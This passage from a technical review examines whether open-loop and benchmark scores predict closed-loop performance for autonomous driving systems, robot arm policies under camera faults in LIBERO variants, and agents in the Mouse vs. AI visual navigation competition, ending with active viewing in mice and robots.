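SafeDrive is the clearest exception. It scores higher than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 on NAVSIM, but its Driving Score is 7 points below Hydra-NeXt's and 9 below VADv2's. It also has the best results of the eight systems for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision.

Wang and colleagues think SafeDrive is too cautious, and that it loses points in closed loop for driving slowly and running out of time, which NAVSIM hardly penalises. Their data don't fit this explanation well. SafeDrive makes more progress on NAVSIM than either of the two systems that overtake it, and Bench2Drive's rules exclude slow-driving penalties from the Driving Score. Caution might still cause problems that don't show up in a four-second plan, such as waiting indefinitely for a gap in traffic. Differences between the tested versions or chance could also account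 for some of the drop.

### Longer drives and families of models

A four-second plan may reveal little about what happens after four seconds. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing the four-second open-loop scores of five systems trained on NAVSIM data with the same networks' closed-loop scores over 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The open-loop scores were a useful guide to the four-second drives, but the correlation fell quickly as the drives got longer. Five systems are too few to estimate the rate of this decline precisely.

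A system trained to improve its open-loop score can do worse in a closed-loop test. DiffusionDriveV2 adds a stage of trial-and-error training that rewards good open-loop scores, and it beats the original DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM. In Zhao and colleagues' eight-second closed-loop test, however, it scored 29.8, while the original scored 43.3.

A 2025 study by the self-driving company Waymo is more encouraging. According to Wang and colleagues, it compared models from a single family, trained with different amounts of data and computing power. Open-loop loss and closed-loop failure rates followed a power law, which developers could use to estimate how much a larger model would improve. The relationship did not hold between different architectures.

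The two findings are compatible. Models from one family receive the same inputs and learn in the same way, so they probably rely on the same shortcuts. This makes a lower loss more likely to mean better driving. When models from different families are compared, a lower loss can also mean that one model has found a shortcut that works only on recordings. A team scaling up its own model can therefore rely on open-loop loss more than a buyer comparing products from different companies.

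### Object detection as a predictor

Some driving systems detect objects in one module and plan the route in another, so developers can test the detector separately. Schreier and colleagues connected 16 lidar detectors to the same planner and let each combination drive in CARLA. The detectors were eight designs, each saved halfway through training and at the end. The table shows the size of the Pearson correlation between each detection measure and the driving results:

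| Detection measure | Driving Score | Number of collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |

RoboBEV uses the nuScenes detection score for its corrupted driving images. Average precision, the usual measure in object detection, did almost as well, and with 16 detectors the difference could easily be due to chance. The last measure compares the planner's path with the one it would choose given every object's true position. It should ignore detection errors that don't matter for driving, yet it was a poorer predictor than the two general measures. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the Driving Score.

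These correlations are much higher than Codevilla and colleagues' 0.39, but the test was also easier. It included half-trained detectors, which probably widened the range of quality. Schreier and colleagues also scored each detector on frames from its own drives, so the frames already contained the situations its mistakes had led to. They did not check whether scores on one fixed set of recordings would predict driving equally well.

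### Predicting driving with damaged images

A score that predicts driving with clear images need not predict it with damaged ones, because damage can change which systems are best. An open-loop score can also fail to register the damage at all. Li and colleagues added corruptions to the camera images of VAD, which also receives the car's speed:

| Input to VAD | Path error (metres) | Collisions (%) | Detection score |
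| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.37 | 0.33 | 45.5 |
| Glare | 0.44 | 0.26 | 41.7 |
| Snow | 0.45 | 0.32 | 36.1 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 34.3 |
| Rain | 0.45 | 0.29 | 29.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.0 |
| Clean images, speed reading halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 45.5 |

With blank images, VAD detects nothing, but its path error rises by only 9 centimetres. Rain raises the error by almost as much, so path error can't distinguish rain from a total loss of camera input. The collision rate falls slightly under all four weather corruptions. VAD looks very robust to bad weather on path error only because its planner makes so little use of the images. Li and colleagues did not test it in closed loop, where a car with blank cameras could not see a bend or a stopped lorry.

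Good driving in familiar conditions can also be a poor guide to driving in new ones. Codevilla and colleagues compared a network trained on plain images with one whose training included blur, noise and changes in brightness, along with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In a familiar town in clear weather, the plain network completed 92% of its trips and the other 88%. In a new town with light rain at sunset, the plain network completed 8% and the other 36%. Their steering errors were almost equal on recordings from the familiar town (0.0014 and 0.0013), but on recordings from the new town the plain network's error was nearly twice as large (0.0092 against 0.0051). For this pair, recordings from the new town were a better guide to driving there than results from the familiar town. But the town and the weather changed together, so the result doesn't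 show how much of the difference came from the rain.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) compares closed-loop driving on 100 standard routes with driving on altered versions of the same routes. The alterations belong to 17 classes, including animals crossing the road in place of pedestrians, cars parked at odd angles, and stop signs partly covered by stickers or snow. They change the scene rather than the camera image, and some also change what the car should do, for example when vehicles block the whole road.

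The success rates of the seven learned systems fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the standard routes. These are the four best:

| System | Standard routes (%) | Altered routes (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 |

PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so poor vision can't explain its large drop in performance. For example, it had learned to change lanes when there were traffic cones beside roadworks, and it failed when the testers removed the cones.

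Across all seven systems, the rank correlation between the two success rates is about 0.82, but among these four it is exactly zero. The four success rates on the altered routes are close, so their order may be due to chance, but PlanT 2.0 no longer has the clear lead it had on the standard routes. If a closed-loop test on standard routes can't identify the best system for altered ones, an open-loop substitute for that test probably can't either.

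Two other projects alter the camera images themselves. A 2025 study of driver-assistance tasks uses 32 image perturbations. RobustE2E tests complete driving systems under 17 corruptions in open loop and adds some closed-loop cases. Those cases can show that a corruption also impairs closed-loop driving, but not whether the systems would rank the same way as in open loop.

No study appears to have tested directly whether an open-loop score predicts driving under corruption. Researchers would need to score a dozen or more driving systems on corrupted recordings, then have the same systems drive under the same corruptions. NAVSIM would be a natural starting point because it uses real camera images, which a tester could blur or darken before the system plans its path. The test should also include blank images, for the same reason that Xie and colleagues included a no-image condition in DriveBench.

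## Disturbing a robot's cameras while it works

A robot arm often has two cameras. One near the table shows the whole scene, and one on the wrist shows what is in front of the gripper. Either camera can freeze, lag or fail, and their images can conflict. Most of these faults involve timing or a mismatch between the two images, so a single corrupted image cannot represent them. Researchers have studied them mainly in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks.

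### How a test with a robot arm runs

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes how LIBERO simulates a Franka Panda arm and gives the policy colour images from both cameras, along with readings of the arm's position. The policy also gets a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". It outputs movement and gripper commands in chunks, often ten at a time, and gets new images after the arm has carried out each chunk.

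A program checks whether the robot has succeeded. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines success as reaching a state that satisfies the instruction within the time limit.

LIBERO has four groups of ten tasks. In the Object group, the arm puts a different grocery item into a basket in each task. In Spatial, it picks up a bowl from the place the instruction describes, and in Goal, all ten tasks use the same scene with different instructions. The Long tasks have more stages, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door.

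### Tests that resembled the training too closely

By 2025, many policies succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO episodes. Zhou and colleagues argued that these scores mostly reflected memorization. LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals as its training tasks, and the objects' starting positions differ so little that a person would hardly notice.

When the salad dressing was replaced with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When the dressing was removed, the arm grasped at the empty spot where it usually stood. OpenVLA and π0, two vision-language-action models, failed every time an object was moved more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. The newer π0.5 tolerated shifts of up to about 0.4 units.

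In the same month, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, normally succeeded in 97.1% of episodes. New backgrounds reduced this to 92.4%, image noise to 76.7% and a different position for the external camera to 59.7%. The largest drop, to 37.2%, came from starting the arm in an unfamiliar pose, which doesn't damage the image.

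LIBERO-Plus sorts 10,030 tasks into five difficulty levels according to how often four of the tested models succeeded, whereas ImageNet-C sets severity by how strongly the images are damaged. The four models therefore often failed at level-5 tasks in LIBERO-Plus, but the images in those tasks may be no more damaged than those in a level-2 task.

Fei and colleagues also trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, so the original failures came largely from unfamiliar views. Its success rate with an unfamiliar starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

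### Four kinds of fault

In these two benchmarks, the policy's images may be noisy or show an unusual scene, but they are almost always up to date and both cameras agree. *LIBERO-VPro* (September 2026) changes that with four kinds of fault:

- Missing evidence: the tester covers an object or the gripper, damages whole frames for a short time, or removes one camera's view.
- Stale images: one camera delivers old images while the other stays current.
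- Conflicting sources: the two cameras disagree, or the policy receives its own predictions in place of camera images.
- Changed scenes: the tester adds distracting objects, changes what the task requires, makes an object's state hard to read or alters the target's shape.

The disturbances fall into 12 categories, with 96 settings in all. Applying these settings to LIBERO's tasks produces 3,296 cases, and each model attempts each case ten times from different starting arrangements. Six models ran about 196,000 episodes in total. Three of them, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, are vision-language-action models. The other three are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

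The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over all settings in each category. "Gripper area" includes the places where the gripper touches the object and where it puts the object down.

| Model | Normal | Target covered | Gripper area covered | Brief damage to whole frames | One view missing | One view stale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0 | 91.3 | 16.2 | 76.4 | 29.3 | 24.0 |
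| π0 | 92.5 | 81.0 | 71.6 | 70.9 | 28.2 | 27.0 |
| π0.5 | 97.2 | 93.4 | 47.5 | 82.8 | 22.7 | 20.5 |
| FastWAM | 98.8 | 93.4 | 69.4 | 81.3 | 10.1 | 17.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0 | 84.7 | 70.4 | 67.9 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| LaWAM | 98.5 | 93.4 | 69.1 | 86.0 | 18.0 | 16.6 |

The normal success rates are poor predictors of the other rates in the table. π0 has the lowest normal rate but the highest rate with the gripper area covered.

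### Stale and missing views

The stale-image settings include three fixed delays, a frozen picture and a replay of earlier images. These images can be sharp, and a classifier would name the objects in them correctly, but the arm has moved since the camera took them. Making one of π0.5's two cameras stale cuts its success rate from 97.2% to 20.5%.

A stale camera image can lower a robot policy's success rate more than a missing one. π0.5 succeeds in 21% of episodes when the image from its external camera is stale and in 43% when that view is missing. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also do worse with the stale view, while the three world-action models do better with it, though not always by much. These figures average over several delays and several ways of removing a view, so the comparison is rough.

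The wrist camera is usually more important than the external one. Without it, π0.5 succeeds in only 2% of episodes. LaWAM is the exception, as it succeeds in 35% of episodes without the wrist camera but 1% without the external one.

Much of this loss comes from the policy's training, since the remaining camera often shows enough to do the task. Fei and colleagues tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained with only the external camera, and it succeeded in 95.3% of ordinary episodes. The two-camera version, which was never trained to work with one view, succeeds only 15.3% of the time in *LIBERO-VPro* when it has to work from the external camera alone.

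### Contradictions and badly timed damage

The tester makes the cameras contradict each other by editing one view and leaving the other unchanged. The two views may differ in how many objects they show, whether a particular object is present, where it is, or what state it is in. Each image is plausible by itself, so a test that scores images separately would find no damage in either.

π0.5 still succeeds in 79% of episodes when the cameras disagree about the number of objects and in 74% when they disagree about an object's state. The rate falls to 57% for disagreements about whether an object exists and to 53% for disagreements about its position. *LIBERO-VPro* cautions that success here doesn't prove that the model resolved the conflict. An extra bowl in one view, for instance, may leave the right bowl exactly where the policy expects it.

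Other settings black out whole frames or fill them with noise during one phase of the task. Corrupting the frames hurt performance less during the grasp than while the arm was reaching for the object, carrying it or about to put it down, though the pattern varied between models. OpenVLA-OFT's performance fell more when the corruption came early, and π0's and LaWAM's fell more when it came after the grasp.

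This looks odd given that covering the gripper hurt all six models' performance more than covering the target or its destination. Both findings make sense if a policy needs to see the gripper mainly while steering it towards something. By the time of the grasp, the gripper may already be in place and only have to close. In terms of the performance difference lemma, a bad frame would do little harm at that point because few actions can still go wrong.

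### Succeeding with the target hidden

π0.5's 93.4% with the target covered looks like impressive robustness. The masks cover 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the object, however, and four schedules control when it is visible, so the average includes many episodes in which the robot saw a good part of it. But partial visibility can't explain the whole score. If all the losses had occurred with complete masks, and the four mask sizes count equally, π0.5 would still have succeeded in about 82% of those episodes.

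A robot could succeed with the object masked by noticing where it was before the mask appeared, or by working out its position from the rest of the scene. It could also reach for the place where the object stood in training. For this reason, *LIBERO-VPro* treats masking scores as diagnostic and does not assume that higher is better.

One of its distractor tests helps to tell these explanations apart. The tester moves the target nearby and puts another object in its usual place. Nothing is hidden, so a robot that finds the target by looking has all the information it needs. Yet no model succeeds in more than about 22% of episodes:

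| Model | Success with a distractor in the target's usual place (%) |
| --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 22.3 |
| LaWAM | 14.5 |
| LingBot-VA | 8.0 |
| FastWAM | 4.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.3 |

Part of the drop could come from having to grasp an object in an unfamiliar position. But the test also recorded what the gripper touched, and the arm went to the old place and touched only the distractor much more often.

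This also casts doubt on some of the reassuring results. π0.5 succeeded in 88% to 94% of episodes when the distractor merely shared the target's category, colour, shape or use. It may have told the objects apart or gone to the usual place and ignored everything else.

Changing what the arm has to do also lowers the success rate more than making the image hard to interpret. π0.5 succeeded 65% of the time when a normally open container was shut and 30% of the time when an object lay in an unusual pose. When the tester made the state of the container or object look ambiguous without changing it, the rates were 97% and 84%. Here too, a policy that repeats its usual movements would do well in the ambiguous scenes and badly in the changed ones.

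### Do the policies use their cameras at all?

Robot policies use their camera images, at least in the sense that they fail without them. *DeRail* (2026), a paper on changing a robot's instructions halfway through a task, replaced every camera image with the same plain grey one. It tested five policies for 2,000 episodes each, and their success rates ranged from 0% to 1.9%. Fei and colleagues got nearly the same result with black images. So the policies don't simply play back a recorded movement. *DeRail* found that seeing the gripper close to an object was especially important for keeping the usual movements going.

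It also replaced the instruction with "remain still" without changing the images. π0.5 completed 55.6% of the original tasks anyway, apparently because the scene alone triggered the familiar behaviour. In the Goal group, where ten tasks share the same scene, it completed only 12.8%.

A grey image is a harsh test, though, because it is also unlike anything in the training data. Another experiment in *LIBERO-VPro* avoids this problem. LingBot-VA can generate pictures of what it expects to see next. The testers gave it a real observation at the start of each episode and afterwards fed it only its own predicted pictures. Its overall success rate fell from 97.0% to 53.8%:

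| Task group | Real images (%) | Own predictions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | 97 | 81 |
| Spatial | 95 | 60 |
| Object | 98 | 52 |
| Long | 98 | 22 |

The steep fall on Long fits the paper's explanation that prediction errors accumulate, since longer tasks give the predicted scene more time to drift from the real one. Still, the model finished the task in more than half of all episodes without seeing what its arm was actually doing. With grey images, *DeRail* found that LingBot-VA succeeded in only 0.1% of episodes. The two papers used different versions of the model for three of the groups, but both used the official version for Long, where it scored 22% with predicted images and 0% with grey ones. For many LIBERO tasks, whether the images look familiar seems to matter more than whether they are accurate.

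GPT-4o raised a similar problem when answering questions about driving scenes, because it scored about as well with no picture as with a damaged one. Removing the picture isn't enough to detect this kind of reliance on habit in a robot arm. The tester also has to move something so that the habitual action fails.

### Two hundred episodes on a real arm

*LIBERO-VPro* repeated four of the faults on a physical Franka Research 3 arm, using the policies π0.5 and LaWAM. In one task, the arm had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. The other task, moving an object across the table, had fewer stages. Each figure below is the percentage of ten episodes that succeeded.

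| | Normal | External view black | Target hidden from external camera only | Distractor in usual place | External view late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, pick and place | 100 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| LaWAM, pick and place | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| π0.5, move | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| LaWAM, move | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

With ten episodes, each success changes the success rate by 10 percentage points, so only large differences are informative. The distractor result clearly carries over, with one success in 40 attempts. LaWAM's dependence on the external camera also carries over, since LaWAM never succeeded with that view blacked out.

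Other success rates were much lower on the real robot than in simulation. Without the external view, π0.5 succeeded in 43% of simulated episodes but in only one of 20 real ones. When an object appeared in only one camera's view, the two models succeeded in 57% and 61% of simulated episodes but in only three of 40 real ones combined. These simulated figures cover edits to either camera's view, while the real test always hid the target from the external camera.

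The simulated and physical results differ most when the external camera is delayed. In simulation, π0.5 did worse with a stale external view than with none. On the real arm, it did better with a delayed view than with none in both tasks, and the delay made no difference in the move task. The real delay lasted only one planning cycle, whereas the simulated average includes several delays, frozen images and replays. A short task that needs few corrections may also tolerate a late image better. The physical results therefore support the claim that these faults can be serious, but they don't confirm the simulator's ranking of them.

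### Faults elsewhere in the loop

Cameras are only one part of the loop that can fail. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven vision-language-action models with 22 perturbations of the images, the instruction, the arm's position readings, the commands and the surroundings. Each perturbation had three severities, and the whole experiment took 93,800 episodes. Like RoboBEV, they report retention, here the perturbed success rate divided by the clean one. Two of the models change places once the perturbations begin:

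| | Clean success (%) | Perturbed success (%) | Retention (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |

AVA-VLA leads on clean tasks by two episodes out of 200, so the clean test can't reliably separate the models. Under perturbation, CogACT leads by almost 9 points over 13,200 episodes per model. Some of that lead is unrelated to vision, because AVA-VLA almost always fails when irrelevant clauses are added to the instruction. On the ten image perturbations alone, CogACT still leads, 57.3% to 51.2%.

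These averages hide very different reactions to the same fault. The next table gives success rates in per cent at the three severities of motion blur and with every command delayed by one, three or five steps.

| Model | Blur: mild | Medium | Strong | Delay: 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 65.0 | 34.5 | 0.5 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 35.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.0 | 26.5 | 2.0 | 59.0 | 44.0 | 14.5 |
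| TBD-VLA | 65.5 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 65.0 | 55.0 | 42.5 |
| UniVLA | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 51.0 | 34.0 | 15.5 |

π0.5 fails almost completely under strong blur, while TBD-VLA does about as well with strong blur as with mild blur. Delaying commands, by contrast, hurts every model more as the delay gets longer. Average retention across all seven models and three delays is 47.7%, and retention with the longest delay ranges from 15.7% to 44.5%. Replacing 5% to 20% of commands with "do nothing" does less harm, with average retention of 70.2%. This may be because a "do nothing" command only makes the arm pause, whereas a late command moves it in a way that suited an earlier position.

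Delaying a command has much the same effect as delaying an image, because in both cases the arm responds to an earlier situation. An open-loop test on recorded images can't detect a command delay, because the delay doesn't change the policy's output for each image.

### Reading the retention figures

The perturbations may not cause all of the loss in LIBERO-MOR. π0.5 succeeds in 97% of clean episodes but in only 74.5% with very light JPEG compression, and in almost the same share with slight noise or small lighting changes. With one, three and five extra objects on the table, it succeeds in 75.5%, 82% and 93% of episodes, so it appears to improve as the table gets more crowded. Chen and colleagues suggest chance and task-specific effects as possible reasons for small reversals, but they don't explain why even the mildest changes lower π0.5's success rate by more than 20 points.

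*DeRail* notes that π0.5's standard set-up doesn't use a separate reading of the arm's position. If the version in LIBERO-MOR doesn't either, removing that reading should change nothing, yet π0.5's success rate was about 71% when it was removed. Something common to all the perturbed episodes may therefore be lowering the scores. Such a problem would affect comparisons between severities of the same fault less than it would affect the retention figures.

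Retention under single faults also can't predict retention when two occur together, so a robot that passes separate tests for darkness and a knocked camera may still fail when it faces both. If a model retained 80% of its success under noise and 60% with a moved camera, independent effects would leave it with 48% under both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of perturbations on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each condition, and found that it consistently retained less than the product of its separate retention rates.

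A policy can also do well on recordings but fail when it controls the arm, even with uncorrupted images. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let It Be Simple*, removed the arm's position readings from a small policy's inputs. On recorded demonstrations, its movement errors stayed within about 7% of the complete policy's. In closed loop, its success rate on the Object tasks was 18.2%, compared with 99.6% for the complete policy. They then restarted both policies from the same moments, just before the grasp in episodes where the policy without the readings had failed. The complete policy succeeded in 34 of 36 attempts, and the policy without the readings succeeded in two.

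## Mice and artificial agents on the same visual task

When a robot arm fails at its task under strong blur, we can't tell from the failure alone whether a better system could have succeeded with the same images. An animal that succeeds under similar conditions would show that the task is still possible. *Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a competition where mice and software agents steer through the same virtual landscape. The paper proposes the competition as an alternative to still-image benchmarks such as ImageNet-C.

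### Five seconds to reach a target

The landscape has trees, shrubs, grass and shadows that move in the wind. At the start of each trial, a grey object about as bright as its surroundings appears within 30 degrees of straight ahead. A trial succeeds if the mouse or agent touches the object within five seconds.

The mouse runs on a hollow polystyrene ball, 23 centimetres across, that floats on air while a mount holds the mouse's head still. Sensors track the ball, and a computer moves the mouse's viewpoint to match, so the mouse can turn and move forwards, backwards or sideways. Three screens fill 200 degrees of its view. Schneider and colleagues restricted the mice's water and gave them a small drop for each success.

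In training, the target first appeared straight ahead, then farther away as the mouse improved. Later it also appeared to the left or right. A mouse counted as an expert once it succeeded in 70% of a session's trials at the full distance of 0.77 metres. The 14 mice took about 13 sessions on average to reach this level. The competition's baseline came from three expert mice over six sessions of about 210 trials each.

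The software agent receives a grey image of 86 × 155 pixels and outputs three numbers, for movement forwards or backwards, movement sideways and rotation. (The Mouse vs. AI (2025) training guide for contestants lists only two.) The agent learns by trial and error, with a reward of +20 for reaching the target and −1 for each step before that. This favours short routes, since the total reward is about −10 for a 30-step route and −20 for a 40-step one.

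Contestants could train their agents on normal and foggy views. The organisers then tested the agents on both, and on three secret perturbations. According to the guide, the mice trained only on normal views, so fog was new to them but not to the agents.

The mice and agents also received different images. If the agent's image matches the middle screen, it covers only about 62 degrees, less than a third of the mouse's view. But it contains finer detail than a mouse can see.

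### A score that depends mostly on the worst condition

The competition ranked agents by this formula:

Score = ½ × average success rate + ½ × minimum success rate

Half of the score is the average success rate across all five conditions, and the other half is the success rate in the worst one. The worst condition therefore has a weight of 60%, and each of the others has a weight of 10%. An agent that always succeeds in four conditions and succeeds half the time in the fifth has an average of 90% but a score of only 70%. This makes a large loss in a single condition easier to see than in mCE, which only averages across corruptions.

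Schneider and colleagues' first finding was that the mice kept succeeding under difficult conditions, while the baseline agents often failed. The baselines' vision networks ranged from a single layer to a ResNet-18. In an earlier conference abstract, *Uncovering behavioral strategies*, Schneider (2025) compared mice with an agent that had a two-layer network. Both learned the task within a few hundred trials, moved at similar speeds and came to favour one side, but the mice coped better with most perturbations. Neither the paper nor the abstract gives success rates for these comparisons, so the size of the mice's lead is unclear.

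### A two-layer network wins

The competition took place at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, describe their winning network and several that did worse. The last column gives the average over the other four conditions, which can be calculated from the average and the minimum.

| Network | Average (%) | Minimum (%) | Score | Other four conditions (%) |
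| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet, 24 layers | 81.0 | 51 | 66.0 | 88.5 |
| ResNet, 4 layers | 91.4 | 84 | 87.7 | 93.3 |
| ResNet, 4 layers, with data augmentation | 72.6 | 47 | 59.8 | 79.0 |
| Two layers | 94.2 | 89 | 91.6 | 95.5 |
| Two layers with gating | 95.6 | 88 | 91.8 | 97.5 |
| Two layers with gating and normalisation (winner) | 96.8 | 94 | 95.4 | 97.5 |

Gating lets the network turn some visual features up and others down. Normalisation subtracts a running average from the image and divides the result by the usual variation. Pham and colleagues think normalisation helped because it reduces the effect of overall changes in brightness. This explanation works only if the running average keeps updating during the test, since an average fixed in training would leave a dark image darker than usual.

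Pham and colleagues call the second measure the "modified" success rate. They describe it as success under perturbation and the first measure as success under standard conditions only. The organisers' paper and guide both define the second measure as the minimum, and the published numbers fit the organisers' definitions. All six minimums are whole numbers, as expected from a single condition with 100 trials, and five of the six averages are multiples of 0.2, as expected from 500 trials in total.

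The six whole-number minimums also help with a contradiction in the organisers' paper, which gives 100 trials per condition in one place and 500 in another. With 500 trials, a minimum could just as easily be 88.2 or 88.6, and all six would be whole numbers by chance only about once in 16,000 times. So most of these results probably come from 100 trials per condition. The exception is the 24-layer network, whose unrounded average of 80.96 would require more.

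The definition also affects how to interpret the 24-layer network's scores of 81% and 51%. Pham and colleagues treat them as a 30-point fall from normal to perturbed views, and conclude that the network had memorised its training views. But if 51% is the minimum, the network still averaged 88.5% in the other four conditions, at least three of which were perturbed, so it had a serious weakness but did not fail under perturbation in general. Deep networks are also harder to train by trial and error, and Pham and colleagues report that some of theirs never learned the task. The result is therefore weak evidence that small networks are inherently more robust.

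Normalisation raised the score by 3.6 points, but with 100 trials per condition that is only six more successes, 484 out of 500 instead of 478. Those six have a large effect because they raised the minimum from 88% to 94%, while the average over the other four conditions stayed the same. Chance could easily produce such a difference. Chance could also explain the winner's 94%, so that result doesn't show that any perturbation harmed it. If its true success rate were 96.8% in every condition, its worst result would still be 94% or lower in about four out of ten evaluations.

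Data augmentation means altering the training images to try to make a network more robust. Pham and colleagues added rain, fog, darkness, changes in brightness and contrast, and random masks to the four-layer ResNet's training. The score fell from 87.7 to 59.8, a drop far too large to be chance, and the average over the other four conditions fell by 14 points. They suggest that the altered images looked unrealistic and misled the network.

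### Are mice still ahead?

The organisers gave contestants the mice's success rate in each condition, but their paper doesn't include these figures. The Mouse vs. AI (2025) page for the December workshop also has no scores for mice or agents, though it says that mice often outperform artificial agents in poor visibility.

Even without the mice's figures, we know they can be at most 6 points ahead of the winners' agent, which succeeded in 94% of trials in its worst condition. The expert mice routinely succeeded in more than 70% of trials, so the agent may well be ahead of them. In these five conditions, this agent has almost certainly closed the large gap that the organisers found with their baseline agents. The gap could still reappear with other agents or harsher perturbations.

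However, a mouse's success rate depends on more than its vision. A mouse can also fail because it runs slowly or is no longer thirsty, and the sessions ended when the mice had drunk enough and began to run less. Retention would be a fairer comparison. A mouse that succeeded in 75% of normal trials and 72% of foggy ones would retain 96% of its success rate, about as much as the best agent, even though it failed far more often than the agent did.

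Mice also seem to need less practice. Their 13 sessions, at 150 to 300 trials each, come to between 2,000 and 4,000 trials. The winning agent trained for 1.75 million steps. Failing agents earned about −50 per trial, which suggests that a five-second trial allows about 50 steps and that the winning agent had roughly 35,000 trials or more. But the mice had a lifetime of visual experience before the task and the agents' networks had none, so these figures don't settle which learns more efficiently.

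### Comparing the networks with mouse brains

The competition also measured how closely each network's activity resembled that of the mice's visual cortex. The organisers recorded neurons while mice did the task, then passed the same video through each network and used a linear model to predict the neurons' activity from the network's. The score is the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity. The best network, a deep one with 17.8 million parameters, scored 0.152, while a small network similar to the robustness winner scored 0.145.

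Networks that do the task well are therefore not necessarily the most brain-like, although the difference here is tiny. This part of the competition is an open-loop test, even though the video came from a closed-loop task.

### Moving to reduce uncertainty

In Mouse vs. AI, the target is always in view at the start, so there is little reason for an agent to look around. The winning network has no memory of earlier images, and the task hardly requires it. In many real tasks, the first view is not enough, and the animal or robot has to move to get a better one.

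*Active Visual Perception* counts an action as active viewing only if the system chooses it partly for the view it expects to get, and that view then affects a later decision. A robot that happens to get a better view while following a fixed route doesn't qualify.

In simple cases, we can calculate how much a better view is worth. Suppose a television is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a blurred view gives the correct side with probability q. The remaining uncertainty, in bits, is

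H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

Before the robot looks, its uncertainty is 1 bit. If its answer from the doorway is right 60% of the time, 0.97 bits remain, so it has learned almost nothing. If its answer from two metres closer is right 90% of the time, 0.47 bits remain. A benchmark that contains only the photograph from the doorway would score the robot at 60%, whether or not it would have known to move closer.

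### Mice that walk closer before choosing

*Mice actively seek better views to make visual decisions* (2026) describes an experiment, led by the Swiss university EPFL, that tested whether mice move to get more information, a strategy known as infotaxis. Mice walked freely in front of a screen that continuously redrew a 3D scene from their current position. They had learned to tell a white teardrop from a black one and to walk to the side with the white one.

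The researchers then put virtual walls in front of both teardrops, with a narrow gap in the middle. In the hardest condition of the first experiment, a mouse could see only 10% of each teardrop from the starting area. As it walked towards the screen, its view through the gap widened and it could see more of the teardrops.

When most of the teardrops were hidden, the mice walked closer before choosing, slowed down and took more winding paths. They sometimes turned back when new evidence appeared. Across five levels of occlusion, the less they could see, the closer they went. They did this the first time they met the walls, so they did not learn it through practice with hidden teardrops.

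Mice that went closer tended to choose correctly more often in the hardest conditions. This is only a correlation, and mice that go closer also take longer, so the extra time may have helped rather than the better view. Freezing the picture in some trials, so that walking closer revealed nothing new, would be one way to check. If the mice that went closer still chose correctly more often, the better view could not be the reason.

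In *Active sensing during a visual perceptual decision-making task*, Ghani and Yang (2026) used controls of this kind with mice whose heads were held still. The mice turned a wheel to move a pattern on a screen. When the pattern was faint, some mice wiggled the wheel, and they judged the pattern more accurately when they did. The wiggles moved the pattern back and forth about 11.5 times a second, close to the rate at which rodents see faint patterns best.

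When Ghani and Yang disrupted the link between the wheel and the picture, the mice wiggled less, which suggests they had been wiggling in order to see. The benefit of wiggling remained after Ghani and Yang controlled for how alert the mice were. Only some of the mice used this strategy, so an average over all of them would understate its value.

Movement can also make up for poorer eyesight. *Distance estimation from monocular cues in an ethological visuomotor task* (2022) found that mice can judge distances accurately without relying on binocular vision, and its editors credit active viewing for the mice's steady performance when their vision is worse.

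How much movement helps depends on what degrades the image. Fog and walls are part of the scene, so moving closer leaves less fog between the robot and the television or reveals more of the television. A droplet on the lens moves with the camera, but a small turn can bring the television out from behind it. Blur across the whole lens stays the same wherever the robot goes, so moving closer helps only by making the television look bigger.

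### A robot that sways to see through leaves

Robots can use movement in the same way. *How Robot Dogs See the Unseeable* (Bimber, 2026) describes a walking robot that sways from side to side when plants block its view. Many insects sway like this to judge distance, because nearby things shift more than distant ones.

The robot takes a series of pictures as it sways. A computer aligns them at a chosen distance, then combines them. Suppose the robot moves its camera one metre sideways. An object 10 metres away shifts by about 6 degrees and a leaf 2 metres away by about 27. When the pictures are aligned on the object, the leaf is in a different place in each one, so it becomes a faint smear in the combined picture. The result resembles a picture from a camera with a lens a metre wide.

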